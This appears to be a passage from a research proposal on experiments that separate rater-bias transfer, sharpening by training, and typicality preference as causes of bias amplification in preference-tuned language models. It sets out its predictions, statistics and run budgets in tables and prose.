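| Training | Rater-bias transfer | Sharpening by the training itself | Typicality preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | slope 1, intercept on the raters' side | slope above 1, intercept 0 | slope above 1, intercept 0 |
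| Reversed labels | slope 1, intercept on the other side | slope above 1, intercept 0 | slope below 1, intercept 0 |
| Random labels | no average change | slope above 1, intercept 0 | no average change |
| Matched pairs | slope 1, intercept on the raters' side | slope above 1, intercept 0 | slope 1, intercept 0 |
| Reward of λ·ln π_ref | slope 2 | slope above 2 | slope 2 |
| Crossed raters and models | each model moves towards its raters | each model moves further to its own side | each model moves further to its own side |

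Reversing the preference labels affects the two kinds of sharpening differently. If raters prefer typical text, the reversal changes the exponent from 1 + λ/β to 1 − λ/β, so the tuned model's leanings shrink. Sharpening that comes from the training process doesn't depend on which response won each pair, so it should be the same with the original or reversed labels.

The pairs need to be matched closely for likelihood. With Zhang and colleagues' weight of 0.57 on average log-probability per token and β = 0.1, typicality can add at most 0.06 to the log-odds if pairs are matched to within 0.01 on that average. The researchers should also match the pairs for quality, using ratings from people outside both pools, because correlated selection could otherwise still produce an intercept.

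The crossed arm also covers the case where raters happen to share a model's leanings, because each model has one rater pool that disagrees with it. Suppose that one starting model gives the biased answer 70% of the time and the other 30%, and that tuning either shifts the log-odds up or down by 0.405 or sharpens them with γ = 1.5.

| Starting leaning | Raters favour | After transfer | After sharpening |
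|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | the biased answer | 78% | 78% |
| 70% | the unbiased answer | 61% | 78% |
| 30% | the biased answer | 39% | 22% |
| 30% | the unbiased answer | 22% | 22% |

An experiment can separate the two explanations only if the model's own leanings differ from its raters'. When they match, both explanations predict the same result, and this may be true of most existing comparisons.

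### β, seeds and sample size

At β = 1, a shift of 0.405 requires a 60% majority of raters, which takes about 100 votes to measure. At β = 0.1, a 51% majority is enough, but measuring it takes about 10,000 votes, so the crossed arm is much easier to run at β = 1. Developers normally use much smaller values of β, so the other arms should cover a range such as 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

If 51% of raters prefer the biased answer, the intercept should be about 0.8, 0.4, 0.13 and 0.04 at those four values. A typicality preference should raise the slope in the same proportions. There is no reason to expect side effects of training, such as clipping or the squeezing effect, to follow this pattern. These predictions assume that training gets close to its exact solution, so the researchers should also measure how far each model has moved from its reference policy and extend some runs to see whether the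 leanings are still changing.

Random labels require many repetitions. With N coin-toss labels per question, the winning share differs from 50% by chance, so a question's log-odds after tuning will have a standard deviation of about 2/(β√N) around the starting value. With 100 labels and β = 0.1, that is 2, as large as the drift in the earlier two-answer example. Across 100 questions whose starting log-odds have a standard deviation of 0.8, a single run would give the slope a standard error of about 0.25. Eight runs would reduce it to about 0.09, low enough to detect a slope of 1.25. A network that shares its weights across questions may average out some of this noise or add to it.

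Each run needs its own coin tosses and its own random order of training examples, because a single run can be misleading. When Mao and colleagues trained the later model on its own fresh answers, half of the eight runs reached between 59% and 77.5% accuracy, and hardly any gained close to the average of 26.8 points. Researchers who publish only their best run, or stop when the effect looks largest, would find sharpening even if their results were pure noise.

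Sampling the models is the easier part, because 400 answers to one question can separate the two explanations. At a 30% leaning, the standard error of the log-odds is 1/√(400 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 0.11, so the difference between a before and an after measurement has a standard error of about 0.15. Sharpening with γ = 1.5 lowers the log-odds of that question by 0.42, while the tilt raises them by 0.41. The sampling noise would flatten the fitted slope by only about 2%. The standard error of a single measurement is larger near the extremes (0.23 at a 95% leaning and 0.5 at 99%), which is another reason to start with leanings between 20% and 80%. The researchers should collect written answers even where they can read one-word probabilities directly, because sharpening can favour different sides in the two formats.

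Real results would probably mix the causes, but comparing the arms can separate them. Suppose true labels gave a slope of 1.6 and an intercept of 0.3, random labels gave a slope of 1.2, and matched pairs gave a slope of 1.2 and an intercept of 0.3. Training itself would then account for a slope of 1.2. Raters' taste for typical or well-written text would explain the rise from 1.2 to 1.6, and their preference for the biased answer would explain the intercept. If the positive control gave a slope of 1.3 instead of 2 or more, training would have stopped well short of its exact solution, and a slope near 1 in the other arms would be weak evidence against sharpening.

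Running the first five arms at four values of β with eight seeds takes 160 training runs, and the crossed arm at β = 1 takes another 32. A team with less computing power could begin with random labels at β = 0.1 and the crossed arm, which together need 40 runs. The random-label arm is worth running with RLHF as well as DPO, because a reward model trained on random labels may keep some of its pretrained network's leanings. A slope above 1 under RLHF but not under DPO would suggest that the reward model is the cause.
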